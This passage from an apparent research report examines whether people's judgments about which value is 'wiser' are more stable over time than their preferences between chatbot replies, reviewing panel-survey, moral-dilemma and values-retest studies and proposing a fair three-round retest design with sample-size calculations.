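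People also expect their present outlook to last. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked some how much their personality, values or preferences had changed over the past ten years, and others how much they expected these to change over the next ten. At every age, people reported more change over the past decade than people ten years younger predicted for the decade ahead. Quoidbach and colleagues concluded that people underestimate how much they will change.

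Critics have objected that the gap might come from errors in memory rather than prediction. If people exaggerate how much they used to differ, as Wilson and Ross's results suggest, then their modest forecasts of change could be about right. Either way, a participant's confidence that she will always think growth is wiser than adherence is poor evidence that she will. Asking people in the first round whether their answers are final therefore can't replace a second round of questions.

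Some voters may have no opinion on an issue to begin with. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, compared what the same Americans said about political issues in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews, when ten in twenty would have done so by chance. Answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart, but they should have matched less well if people had been gradually changing their minds. Converse inferred that on some issues a minority held firm opinions and most of the rest answered more or less at random. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, blamed much of the instability on vague questions, which can draw inconsistent answers even from people who have real opinions.

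Converse's respondents answered questions about policy, such as whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business. Few people have ever considered whether exploring options is a wiser guide than listing viewpoints, so non-attitudes seem at least as likely there. Wisdom judgments would be unstable if people without a view answered at random, but they may instead agree with whatever sounds good, which could keep their answers stable.

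Klingefjord and colleagues chose the word "wiser" because they think it gives most people the right intuitions about how to compare values. But "wiser" is also a word of praise, and voters see it after reading about somebody who learned a lesson, so some may be agreeing only that it is good to learn lessons. Chang makes a related point about very general words like "value", which group considerations together but can't be used to rank them. If a voter takes "wiser" to mean only "better in some way", we learn little about discipline or curiosity from her agreement.

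A low switch rate on wisdom questions wouldn't show that voters had any opinion about the values. Voters with no opinion might each say yes to nine stories in ten because the stories sound nice. If they answered independently each time, the chance that a voter changed her answer to a given story when asked again would be 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 percent. That is within the range of 6 to 20 percent that Keswani and colleagues found for choices about kidney patients.

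### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations could produce the same retest result, so researchers would also need other observations. For example, they could show one group the story of a parent who moves from discipline to curiosity, and another group an equally well-written story about the opposite move.

| Why a verdict might last | What researchers should then see |
|---|---|
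| The move removed an error | People who made the move can name the error, seldom go back, and reject the reversed story |
| The wiser value takes in the other one | People weigh the two consistently in new cases and can recognise bad applications |
| People have committed to a value | Verdicts last best among people who live by them, including people with opposite verdicts |
| People are judging from a distance | Preferences about equally distant cases last just as well |
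| People see their own changes as improvements | Verdicts flip when people's own outlooks change, and both directions feel like progress |
| People approve of the word "wiser" | Many people say yes to the story in either direction, and fewer do so when the question uses a neutral word |

If voters have non-attitudes and no habit of agreeing, their verdicts shouldn't last. They should change about as often after a week as after a year, and voters should struggle to explain either answer. The end-of-history illusion would lead more people to expect to keep their verdicts than actually keep them.

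Taylor's explanation and the bias towards seeing change as improvement are the hardest to tell apart, because Pete would feel equally sure of himself under both. To separate them, researchers would have to find people who had switched between the same two values in opposite directions, and ask each person what was wrong with their old value. If Taylor is right about that pair, people who switched in one direction should be able to describe a mistake that the others then admit they are still making. If both groups can only say that they feel wiser now, the bias is the simpler explanation.

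## How to compare stability fairly

Suppose a researcher questions people twice, a month apart, and they change 10 percent of their answers about which of two values is wiser and 15 percent of their answers about which chatbot reply they prefer. The wisdom answers may have changed less only because those questions were easier, offered fewer answers, or got a "yes" from nearly everybody. A fair comparison removes such differences in advance, so that it can test whether wisdom judgments really are more stable. The methods for it come from research on political opinions, moral choices and ratings of AI answers. None of those studies asked which of two values is wiser, so their findings can't show how this comparison would turn out.

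### What the common measures count

The switch rate doesn't distinguish an accidental answer from a real change of mind. Researchers who ask a question more than twice can also use response stability, which Keswani and colleagues calculate as the share of times a person gave her more frequent answer to that question. It ranges from 0.5, for an even split, to 1. The score doesn't depend on the order of the answers, so a parent who says "discipline" five times and then "curiosity" five times scores 0.5, the same as a parent who alternates for ten rounds, even though the first parent may have changed her mind once and for good. The score does depend on the number of rounds. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would average 0.75 over three rounds but 0.62 over ten.

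One minus response stability is the share of answers that depart from a person's usual one, while a switch rate is how often two answers to the same question differ. If a person departs from her usual answer 10 percent of the time, independently each time, two of her answers will differ 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The 6 to 20 percent that Keswani and colleagues report for kidney choices appears to be the share of answers that departed from a person's usual one. If those departures were independent, the matching switch rates would be as high as about 11 to 32 percent.

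Researchers can count reversals on a seven-point scale from "definitely discipline" to "definitely curiosity". A reversal is a pair of answers on opposite sides of the midpoint. This count includes a move from 3 to 5, which may be only a minor fluctuation, but excludes a move from 7 to 5, which may reflect a large loss of confidence. It also excludes moves onto the midpoint.

The test-retest correlation measures whether people keep their places relative to one another. If everyone moved one point towards curiosity between March and June, the correlation would be 1 even though every answer had changed. Hopkins's *Measures of Reliability in Sports Medicine and Science* therefore treats random variation within a person, a shift in the average and the retest correlation as separate measures.

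The correlation also depends on how much people differ. Suppose noise adds a variance of 1 to everyone's answers. If people's real views have a variance of 4, the correlation is 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8. If their real views have a variance of only 1, it drops to 0.5, although each person is as steady as before. *The reliability paradox* gives this as the reason some well-established laboratory tasks in psychology rank individuals unreliably.

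This matters for wisdom questions because most people may lean the same way on them. Suppose everyone answers yes to one question with a probability of 0.9. On a second question, half of people usually say yes and half usually say no, and each person gives their usual answer with a probability of 0.9.

| | Everybody leans towards yes | People split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | 18% | 18% |
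| Repeated answers to expect from the group totals alone | 82% | 50% |
| Test-retest correlation | 0 | 0.64 |

The switch rates are identical, but on the one-sided question, a person's first answer doesn't help predict her second once we know the group totals. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how AI systems use what they know of a person's preferences, contains a real example. Two people who checked its materials agreed on one question 97.75 percent of the time. Both chose the same one answer nearly every time, so chance alone would have produced 97.77 percent agreement, and their agreement corrected for chance was about zero. The same correction works when one person answers twice. A fair test should report the switch rate together with a figure that allows for chance.

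### Why three rounds are better than two

With only two rounds, nobody can tell whether an 18 percent switch rate comes from noise or from people who changed their minds. A third round helps separate the two. If the switches are pure noise, each person gives her usual answer with some fixed probability *p* in every round, and a person who switches is equally likely to have moved to her usual answer or away from it. She repeats the new answer in the third round with probability *p* in the first case and 1 − *p* in the second, which averages to one half whatever *p* is. The average is therefore also one half in a group that mixes firm and wavering people. If the changes are lasting, nearly everyone who switched should repeat the new answer.

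If *L* is the share of switches that were lasting, and *R* is the share of switchers who repeat their new answer in the third round, then:

*R* = *L* + (1 − *L*) ÷ 2, and so *L* = 2*R* − 1

If 60 percent of switchers repeat their new answer, about 20 percent of the switches were lasting.

The idea goes back to Converse's study of American voters, who were interviewed three times. If everyone who changed sides between the first two interviews was answering at random, their second answers should have been useless for predicting their third. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reports that this was almost exactly true for the question about housing and electric power, and fairly close for the others. But the third interview can't show whether the randomness comes from the person or, as Achen argued, from a vague question.

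A more recent example concerns opinions about abortion law rather than judgments of wisdom. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Keskintürk, 2024) lists the answers of 2,344 Americans whom a national survey asked three times, at two-year intervals, whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion for any reason. Between the first two rounds, 433 of them (18 percent) switched answers. Of those, 233 (54 percent) gave the new answer again in the third round, so by the formula only about 8 percent of the switches were lasting. Even with 433 switchers, the margin of error runs from zero to about 17 percent.

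The formula assumes that people who truly change become firm in their new answer. Someone whose chance of saying yes falls from 60 to 40 percent has also changed, but such people would repeat a new answer only 54 percent of the time, which looks almost like noise. In simulations that allowed for small shifts, Vaisey and Keskintürk found that the abortion answers were consistent with anywhere from a tenth of people to everyone changing. Three rounds also don't reliably show who changed. In their simulations for this question, the method correctly picked out only 21 percent of the people who had really changed.

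For answers on a scale, researchers can use a more general version of the test, from *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020). It predicts each person's third answer from her first two and estimates how much weight to give the second. If people vary around a fixed view, the first two answers should predict the third equally well, so the second gets half the weight. If changes last, the second answer should predict the third better than the first does, and its weight rises towards 1. Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 survey items on attitudes and behaviour and concluded that most of the change they observed was short-lived or measurement error.

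Their method can miss two kinds of change. If a discussion moved everyone in a room one point towards curiosity, the weights would not show it, so researchers should report the average shift as well. And if people make lasting changes in every interval, the results look like noise. The first round of questions can also change people's answers by making them form a view. Kiley and Vaisey count that as real change because it lasts. But it would be a problem for public input, because most exercises have only one round and would collect the answers people gave before they had formed a view.

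A lasting change isn't necessarily a reasoned one, either. A participant may drop a verdict because her friends disapprove and never return to it. Researchers therefore have to ask people who switch why they did, and compare their explanations with what they do in the third round.

### Why groups look steadier than individuals

Suppose 31 people vote on whether value A is wiser than value B, and each has a 65 percent chance of favouring A on any occasion. Each person will switch sides between two occasions about 45 percent of the time (2 × 0.65 × 0.35). Individual departures mostly cancel out in the group, so the majority favours A about 96 percent of the time and switches sides between two occasions only about 8 percent of the time.

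Each arrow in a moral graph records the view of a majority. Comparing how often arrows flip with how often single raters change their minds about chatbot replies would therefore make the graph look much steadier, even if wisdom judgments were no more stable than preferences. Taking a majority vote on the replies would increase their stability just as much. With 15 voters, roughly the upper limit for the average arrow in the first trial, the majority in this example would favour A about 89 percent of the time and change sides about 20 percent of the time.

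Averaging can make ratings much more reliable. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), single raters agreed poorly with one another about AI responses in text and audio. Averages of three or four raters were moderately reliable, and about nine were needed for good reliability. The study measured agreement between people, not consistency across repeated answers, but averaging has the same effect on both.

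Totals can also hide change almost completely. Of the 433 people who switched on abortion, 216 moved towards yes and 217 towards no, so the number in favour went from 1,041 to 1,040. But averaging doesn't cancel out influences that push everyone the same way. If a widely reported case made most participants more worried about the Christian girl's health, their individual shifts would add up.

A company that trains a model on people's combined answers may reasonably care most about whether the majority answer stays the same. It should then compare the stability of majority judgments with that of majority preferences, using groups of the same size. But testing whether people's judgments about which values are wiser are more stable than their preferences requires figures for individuals.

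### Differences that could decide the result

The biggest danger is probably that one set of questions is easier than the other, since people answer easy questions more consistently. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 82 people chose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Response stability was about 99 percent on pairs where almost everyone agreed and 86 to 88 percent on controversial pairs. That gap is more than twice the five points between the imaginary switch rates of 10 and 15 percent, even though the questions were all of the same kind. The verdicts in the first moral graph trial may well have been one-sided, given how GPT-4 wrote the stories. Researchers can control for this by first testing all the questions on other people, then pairing each wisdom question with a preference question that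 divides people about as evenly.

A fair comparison also needs to match how strongly people hold their answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose between two AI answers to their own queries, which is close to the preference half of the claim. Ten of them came back after three days and judged 75 pairs again. They chose the same side 68 percent of the time overall, 74 percent where they had first called one answer much better, and 59 percent where they had called it slightly better. If people hold their answers to wisdom questions more strongly, those answers will look more stable for that reason alone. Researchers could account for this by asking how strongly people hold each answer and comparing answers of similar strength.

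Measured stability also depends on the number of possible answers, because a person has more ways to change on a seven-point scale than between yes and no. In the three-day retest, a move to "about the same" counted as a failure to repeat, whereas a question with two options would have forced people to pick a side. Epstein (2025) analysed three surveys with two rounds each and found that people's second answers tend to move away from the nearer end of the scale, by more than random error would explain. If judgments about wisdom clustered at "definitely wiser", they would shift for this reason too. A fair comparison therefore uses the same answer format for both kinds of question.

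*Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, showed in six experiments with 719 people that which of two actions people judge more moral can depend on whether they compare the actions or rate each one. So if participants compare values but rate replies, a difference in stability might come from the task. They should compare in both cases, and the task should stay the same in every round.

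People may also repeat an answer because they remember it. Rettig, Höhne and Blom (2022), in *Memory Effects*, tested recall within a single survey and found it lowest for questions about beliefs and highest for questions about behaviour. Extreme answers were easier to recall than moderate ones. Memory could therefore make one side of the comparison look more stable, especially if a story about a changed parent is easier to remember than two chatbot replies. Waiting longer before repeating the question helps, but perhaps not enough, since Rettig and Struminskaya (2023) thought recall was worth testing even after four months. Researchers can also shuffle the order of the options, as Keswani and colleagues did, and ask people at the end which answers they remember giving.

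Some participants will drop out before the study ends. Of the 1,410 people who entered the study by Keswani and colleagues, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions and only 132 in all five. Those who stay may be more careful, which would make all answers look more stable. If the same people answer both kinds of question, dropout affects both sides of the comparison, but researchers should still check whether the first answers of those who left differed from those of the people who stayed.

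The last difference is the "not sure" option. According to Smith, offering an explicit "don't know" typically raises the share of people who choose it by 20 to 25 percentage points. Moral graph voters could answer "not sure". If the preference question lacks that option, people without an opinion must guess on that question but not on the values question. Both questions should offer "not sure", and researchers should report the switch rate both with and without switches to or from it.

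### A direct test

*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) is a small precedent for a fair comparison. It applied the same three measures to verdicts on particular dilemmas and to agreement with general moral statements, and found them similarly stable. Agreeing with a general statement is not the same as judging one value wiser than another, but the result is some reason not to assume that more abstract judgments are more stable.

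A direct test could use six contexts, including the girl's message and the homework question. For each context, researchers would choose two value cards and write two chatbot replies of similar length and polish, one guided by each card. Participants would say which value is wiser to act on in that context and which reply they would want the chatbot to give. Both questions would have the same four answers: the first option, the second, neither, and not sure. Offering "neither" would remove the ambiguity of "no" in the original vote. Researchers would have to either drop the persuasive stories or show them with both questions. Without the stories, the test would measure the stability of wisdom judgments in general, not of Moral Graph Elicitation as a whole.

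Participants would answer both kinds of question, on separate days and in random order, to reduce the pressure to make their preferences match their verdicts. They would do this three times, a month apart. Between the first and second rounds, a random third would do nothing, another third would discuss the contexts in small groups, and the remaining third would read an argument against each of their first answers. Researchers would check beforehand that the arguments against verdicts and against preferences were about equally strong.

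A few extra questions would repeat others in different wording. The same people must see both versions because, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, comparing separate groups doesn't accurately estimate how much wording affects people's answers. Participants should also explain what they took "wiser" to mean, to catch the consistent misreadings that Ghafouri and colleagues warn about.

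The test has to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of telling a 15 percent switch rate from a 10 percent one, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, researchers need this many answers in each condition:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

These answers must be independent, but six answers from one person aren't, because some people switch more than others. If the correlation between one person's answers is a modest 0.1, researchers need about 50% more answers, or 1,020 per group. That means 170 people in each of the three groups, or 510 in all. If people dropped out at the same rate as in the study by Keswani and colleagues, researchers would have to recruit about 1,800. The 75 repeated answers in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were too few to detect a difference of this size.

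Estimates of lasting change would be rougher. With 1,020 answers and a 15 percent switch rate, about 150 answers would change between the first two rounds, and the share of those changes that last would be uncertain by at least 16 percentage points in either direction.

### Which results would count against the claim

Before the first round, researchers should publish how they will interpret each possible result. Otherwise a defender of the claim could call every changed verdict a reasoned change, and a critic could call it noise. In the table, "clearly" means that the 95 percent margin of error excludes a tie.

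| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Wisdom judgments switch clearly less in all three groups, and chance-corrected figures agree | Supports the claim |
| They switch clearly less when people are only asked again, but no less after discussion or counter-arguments | Supports the claim for repeated questions and refutes it for discussion or argument |
| They switch less overall, but not when compared with equally divisive and equally strong preferences | Refutes the claim, because easier questions explain the difference |
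| The margin of error rules out an advantage of five points or more | Refutes any advantage large enough to justify much extra effort |
| They switch clearly more, and about half of those who switch repeat the new answer | Refutes the claim, because wisdom judgments are noisier |
| They switch clearly more, but nearly all who switch keep the new answer and can give a reason | Refutes the claim as worded, but suggests that changes in wisdom judgments are more often reasoned |

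The five-point minimum is a choice, and a company that finds wisdom questions expensive to ask might require ten. If the margin of error includes both a tie and a five-point advantage, the result is inconclusive and the researchers need more participants.

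## What happens when people are asked again

Until someone runs such a test, the nearest evidence comes from researchers who asked people other moral questions more than once. Some asked about particular cases, such as which patient should get a kidney, and others asked about general statements and values. If general judgments were clearly more stable than judgments about cases, the claim about wisdom would be more plausible. A few results suggest that they are, but most of the apparent advantage shrinks in fair comparisons.

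### Choices about particular cases

The kidney studies give the most detailed evidence on how often first-order preferences change when people face the same choice again. Keswani and colleagues showed participants 60 pairs of imaginary patients per session, with up to three days between sessions. Each patient had eight features, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, drinks per day before diagnosis and past violent crimes. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. In the easiest of these, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the hardest, the features split four against four. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the difficulty of the pair, and they did so least often on the easiest pairs.

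A person's answer changed more often the closer the two patients came by that person's own weighting of the features. Carelessness doesn't explain these changes well. People were less consistent if they took more features into account, and slightly less consistent if they took longer to decide. Boerstler and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in their earlier, smaller study. On the three pairs that divided participants, answers that matched a person's usual choice took 9 to 10 seconds on average, and answers that went against it took 11 to 14. Participants also had to confirm each choice in a pop-up window, and they went back to change it less than 2 percent of the time, so few of the inconsistent answers look like misclicks.

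Stability in that study averaged 99 percent on easy pairs and 86 to 88 percent on divisive ones, but it varied widely between people. On the divisive pairs, some participants never changed their answers and others split them evenly. Boerstler and colleagues analysed answers from 52 people, and only 5 of them were consistent every time on all six repeated pairs.

Both teams then tested whether the way people decide stayed the same. For each session, they fitted a statistical model that predicts a person's choices from the patients' features, and checked how often the models from two sessions would choose the same patient. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, two models of the same person agreed on an average of 79.6 percent of all possible pairs of patients, and models of two different people agreed on 73.4 percent. For a simulated participant who followed one fixed rule without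 error, agreement was only 89 percent, because a few dozen choices are too few to determine a model exactly. So people decided only somewhat more like they had before than like other people. The gap of about six points probably understates the difference slightly, because the models of different people used data from all their sessions and were therefore less noisy.

Keswani and colleagues found that the agreement between a person's models fell as the time between sessions grew. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but pure noise would not depend on the gap, so some people probably did change how they decided within two weeks. To see how, the researchers split participants at the median for the stability of their answers and again for the stability of their models. The 147 people above the median on both tended to start with a simple way of deciding and to rely more and more on the feature they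 cared about most. The 153 below it on both kept using many features and changing how much each one counted.

The simplification has two possible explanations. Participants may have grown tired and stopped reading everything, or they may have worked out over a few hundred choices what mattered to them. If the second explanation is right, practice alone does some of what a values interview is supposed to do. Keswani and colleagues think that no number of choices can show which explanation is right, and they recommend asking people for their reasons.

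People with unstable answers were also harder for AI to predict. When the researchers trained a small neural network on each participant's choices, it made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often for the group that was unstable on both measures than for the group that was stable on both. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that they trained on all participants' choices together, the difference was 5 points. Some of these errors are unavoidable because no model can predict random answers. But in three of the four comparisons, the neural network's errors for the unstable group also became more frequent as more questions passed since training. Random noise would not make errors more frequent over time, so this is another sign that some of the changes lasted.

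Choices between AI answers may be no steadier. The ten people who repeated their comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* chose the same side 68 percent of the time after only three days, and Ghafouri and colleagues found raters who scored identical replies very differently. All of this evidence is about preferences. To support the claim, a retest of wisdom judgments would have to find more consistency than these studies did. The evidence also suggests that a voter who finds two values closely matched will often change her verdict, whether she is asked which is wiser or which she prefers.

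### The same dilemmas, three weeks running

Rehren studied moral verdicts that are less like ordinary preferences. The participants, nearly all of them British, read six stories in which somebody could cause one death to save several others. In one, a visitor to a chemical plant can redirect poisonous gas from a room with five workers to a room with one. In another, a surgeon can kill a patient and use the organs to save five others. Participants rated whether the person should do it on a seven-point scale from "definitely should" to "definitely should not", then did so again about one week and two weeks later. Rehren changed the characters' names each time to make the stories harder to recognise. Of the 461 people who started, 288 gave usable answers in the first two sessions and 241 in all three.

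Among those 241, the average retest correlation between the first two sessions was 0.67. Within a week, 48 percent of the ratings changed at least a little, and 14 percent crossed the midpoint, reversing the original answer. Only 6 percent of people reversed their verdict on the surgeon, but 20 percent reversed it on the gas. As with the kidney patients, an average for "moral judgments" depends heavily on which cases the researcher picks. Answers were slightly steadier between the second and third sessions, with a correlation of 0.74 and 12 percent reversals.

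Helzer and colleagues (2017) had earlier reported a correlation of 0.66 when people answered five dilemmas of the same kind twice, at least eight days apart. The two results look similar even though Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's average over all five dilemmas, which should be steadier than single answers. Their participants could only answer yes or no, however, and this coarser measure may have cancelled out the benefit of averaging.

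The third session shows that most of the changes did not last. People who had reversed a verdict between the first two sessions had about 7.6 times the odds of reversing again by the third as people who had not. The sizes of the changes are more informative. If ratings only fluctuate around a fixed view, people should undo half of each change on average, so the slope relating one change to the next should be −0.5. If every change lasts and the next one is independent of it, the slope should be 0. Rehren's estimate was −0.39, so on this rough measure close to four-fifths of the variation in people's changes was temporary.

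Few of the changes seem to have been reasoned, either. Rehren expected people who are more willing to reconsider their beliefs to change more verdicts, but scores on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking did not predict how many they changed. This is a weak test, because an open-minded person has no reason to change her mind in a week when nobody offers her a new argument. The participants' own accounts are better evidence. Nearly half said they had thought about or discussed the dilemmas between sessions, but only 16 percent said that this had changed their mind about any of them. Those people accounted for about 19 percent of the reversals, so even if they had a reason for every one, about four out of five reversals would still lack one.

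These participants received no information, objections or organised discussion, so the results can't show how their verdicts would hold up in a debate. The verdicts also concern what somebody should do in a given case, so they are closer to first-order preferences than to judgments about which value is wiser.

### Whether general statements last longer

Rehren had expected verdicts on dilemmas to be unusually unstable, since dilemmas are meant to leave people torn. To test this, Rehren compared the stability of those verdicts with that of answers to two questionnaires about morality in general. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how much people care about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire covers seven areas, including family, reciprocity and property. Both include broad statements that people agree or disagree with, such as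 that people have an obligation to help those who have helped them. These statements are about as abstract as a value card, so the comparison is a rough stand-in for the one this report is about.

The questionnaire figures came from other researchers' studies. Graham and colleagues (2011) retested 123 students on the first questionnaire, and Curry and colleagues (2019) retested 137 people on both. Hatemi and colleagues (2019) gave the first questionnaire to 127 people three times over about three and a half years and published the data, so Rehren could analyse individual statements.

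| What people judged | Time between answers | Retest correlation | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single dilemmas | About a week | 0.67, then 0.74 | 14%, then 12% |
| Single Moral Foundations statements (Hatemi) | 2.5 years | 0.68 to 0.73 | 13 to 20% |
| Single Moral Foundations statements (Hatemi) | 1 year | 0.73 to 0.83 | 10 to 15% |
| Moral Foundations scores (Graham) | 37 days | 0.68 to 0.82 | not available |
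| Moral Foundations scores (Curry) | 1 month | 0.46 to 0.75 | not available |
| Morality-as-Cooperation scores (Curry) | 1 month | 0.66 to 0.87 | not available |

Rehren concluded that the three kinds of judgment were about equally stable. The last three rows support this more strongly than they seem to, because their scores average several statements. Averaging removes noise, which gave the general judgments an advantage over the single dilemmas. Even so, the Moral Foundations scores ranged from clearly less stable than the dilemmas (0.46) to clearly more stable (0.82).

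The two rows for single statements are harder to dismiss. Agreement with them was about as stable over one or two and a half years as verdicts on dilemmas were over one week. There is some sign that views drift with time, since for all five moral foundations the correlation was lower over the longer gap than over the shorter one. The slope between successive changes, −0.32, was also nearer to zero than for the dilemmas, which suggests that more of the changes lasted. A one-week retest of the statements might therefore have produced higher correlations than the dilemmas did. But people who are still answering a survey after three and a half years may be unusually conscientious, and they did not answer the dilemmas. This is weak evidence that general judgments last longer, and a proper test would give both the statements and the dilemmas to the same participants at equal delays.

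The table also suggests caution about relying on any single set of questions. The 137 people in the study by Curry and colleagues answered both questionnaires twice, a month apart. The average retest correlation was about 0.59 for the first questionnaire and 0.74 for the second, although their statements were equally general. So the choice of statements made more difference than the step from dilemmas to general morality. A researcher who retested only a handful of value cards could easily mistake a quirk of those cards for a property of wisdom judgments.

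### Values over several years

Psychologists have followed people's values for much longer. Most use Shalom Schwartz's theory, which sorts values into a few basic types, such as tradition, security, achievement and concern for others. The usual questionnaire describes a person, for instance someone who finds it important to help the people nearby, and asks respondents how similar they are to that person. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, gave it to 270 people in their twenties three times, four years apart. The correlations averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. These are as high as the correlations for dilemmas after a week, though again they are for scores rather than single answers.

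A correlation of 0.69 leaves room for plenty of movement. If scores follow a bell curve, about a quarter of people would switch between the upper and lower halves of the group over the four years. The correlation also misses any change that everybody shares, because it only reflects people's places relative to one another. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues questioned 465 Italian high-school students four times between the ages of 15 and 18. On average, the students came to attach more importance to having power over others and to protecting nature. A student could have kept the same rank in the class on both values while giving different answers every year.

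In the same study, Vecchione and colleagues also measured whether each student kept her own values in the same order of importance. This comes closer to comparing values than measuring whether students kept their rank relative to one another. The correlation between a student's earlier and later order averaged 0.66 over three years. Much of that reflects what nearly all students have in common. If most teenagers put friends above tradition, each of them will appear consistent just by being typical. When the researchers removed the typical order, leaving only what was distinctive about each student, the correlation fell to 0.45. The correlations for students' rank relative to one another on single values ranged from 0.30 for acting independently to 0.56 for following rules.

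That drop matters for judgments of relative wisdom because, if most voters in a moral graph exercise agree that one value is wiser than another, the part of a verdict that is particular to the voter may be far less stable than the whole verdict. But adolescents are still changing, and adults would probably give more stable answers.

### Values against opinions in the same people

Unlike these studies of basic values, *Are Principled Opinions More Likely to Stick?* (Dias, 2025) compared them with preferences. It used a German survey that measured the basic values of 6,956 people up to eleven times and also repeated questions on 31 policy opinions. Scores for two values, concern for others and concern for security and tradition, moved by less than 1 percent of the scale in a typical month. Policy opinions moved by 3.5 percent on average, and only three of the 31 were slightly steadier than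 the less stable of the two values. Of the results so far, this looks the most favourable to the idea that deeper judgments last longer.

Two features of the calculation may exaggerate the difference. First, each value score averages several answers, while a policy opinion is a single answer. Averaging five answers with independent noise would cut the noise by more than half. Second, Dias divided each change by the number of months between surveys. That is reasonable for steady drift but misleading for noise, which is no larger after a year than after a month. If noise moved a typical answer by 6 percent of the scale each time, a question asked once a year would appear to change by 0.5 percent a month, and one asked every two months by 3 percent. Dividing by months therefore distorts the comparison unless the survey repeated both kinds of question at similar intervals. Values may well be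 steadier than policy opinions, but probably by less than these figures suggest.

Dias mainly studied a different question, whether an opinion lasts longer if it fits the person's values. Defenders of wisdom judgments often assume something similar, that these judgments last because they rest on what a person really cares about. In a Dutch survey with rounds about thirteen months apart, people stayed on the same side of an issue 84 percent of the time if their opinion fitted their values and 71 percent if it didn't. But agreement with the person's political party mattered more. In a second German survey, with 21,243 people, opinions that fitted a person's values were 6.6 percentage points more likely to last than opinions that didn't, among people who disagreed with their party on the issue. Among people who agreed with their party, the difference was only 2.3 points.

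Dias had to decide which opinions fit which values, and both surveys measured values only once, when people joined. Both limits could hide some of values' influence. People may also pick a party because it shares their opinions, although values differed little between supporters of different parties in these two countries. Still, the results give reason not to treat a low switch rate as a sign of depth, since loyalty to a group can also keep an answer steady.

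In surveys in the United States, Kiley and Vaisey found that people gave more consistent answers about whether they were liberal or conservative, and about how much the government should do, than about spending on particular programmes. That fits the hope that general judgments are steadier. However, many specific opinions, including those about abortion and legalising marijuana, were also quite consistent. The spending questions asked whether the government was spending too much or too little, so somebody whose priorities never changed could reasonably give a different answer after the budget had changed.

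### Party loyalty as a rival

Political scientists have argued for decades over whether values or party loyalties are the more durable part of a person's politics. *Party Identification and Core Political Values* (2005) found that among Americans followed from 1992 to 1996, party loyalties were more stable than support for equal opportunity, limited government, traditional family values and moral tolerance. By contrast, *Core Political Values and the Long-Term Shaping of Partisanship* (Evans and Neundorf, 2018) estimated that in England, values about economic equality and free enterprise were about twice as stable as party loyalty. It followed 7,582 people between 1991 and 2007 and measured these values with six general statements, such as that there is one law for the rich and one for the poor.

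The disagreement may be partly due to differences between the countries, since party loyalty is stronger in American politics. It is surely also partly due to measurement. Evans and Neundorf used all six answers to sort people into left, centre and right, with a method that allows for error in each answer. The centre held 58 percent of people. The greater stability of values shows up for the left and the right, while the estimate for the centre was about the same as the one for people who supported neither major party. Because the groups are broad, a person could also change several of her six answers and still count as stable.

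Neither study compared values with opinions about particular issues or asked which value was wiser. They are useful here mainly as an example of how the ranking of two kinds of judgment can reverse when researchers change the country, the questions or the number of categories. The same could happen when researchers compare wisdom judgments with preferences.

### A steady leaning behind unsteady answers

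People can switch answers often but rarely change them for good. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, analysed the same 183 American survey questions as before, but separately for three groups of respondents, giving 536 sets of answers. A model in which answers vary around a fixed leaning fitted better in 71 percent of cases, and one in which changes last fitted better in 16 percent. Neither was clearly better in the rest. The lasting-change model fitted better in all three groups for only three questions, which were about habits and possessions rather than opinions (reading newspapers, going to bars and owning a gun).

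Vaisey and Kiley point out that people whose views are "settled" in this sense can still change their answers. Someone with a fixed 60 percent tendency to say yes will contradict herself nearly half the time when asked twice. If judgments of relative wisdom work the same way, a single vote is a poor measure of a leaning that may be very durable, and designers could measure it better by asking each person several times. The claim would then be partly right about people's leanings even if individual votes changed as often as preferences do. But the same would be true of preferences, so repeated questioning would improve the measurement of both.

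These surveys followed each person for only four years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) argues that such short surveys make lasting change look rarer than it is. It draws on six much longer surveys and allows for both the influence of a person's early years and later adaptation to major life events. A voter who judges discipline wiser than curiosity at 25 may judge differently at 35, while raising a ten-year-old who refuses to do homework. A retest after a month would miss this change, and treating it as noise would be a mistake.

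### From rating one value to comparing two

Like judgments of relative wisdom, the general statements in these studies are abstract and have little to do with any one choice. The formats are also partly similar, since Schwartz's questionnaire describes a fictional person and the moral graph trial told stories about one. But people answering the questionnaire rate how much the person is like them, while participants in the trial judged whether the person had become wiser. The questionnaires also name no context. They deal with familiar matters such as safety, success and helping others, whereas hardly anyone has a lifelong view on whether exploring options is a wiser guide than listing viewpoints.

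The largest difference is that in most of the questionnaires, people rate values one at a time. A woman could say every year that both religious adherence and personal growth are very important to her, which would make her ratings almost perfectly stable, even if she changed her mind every year about which is the wiser guide for answering the girl who is considering an abortion.

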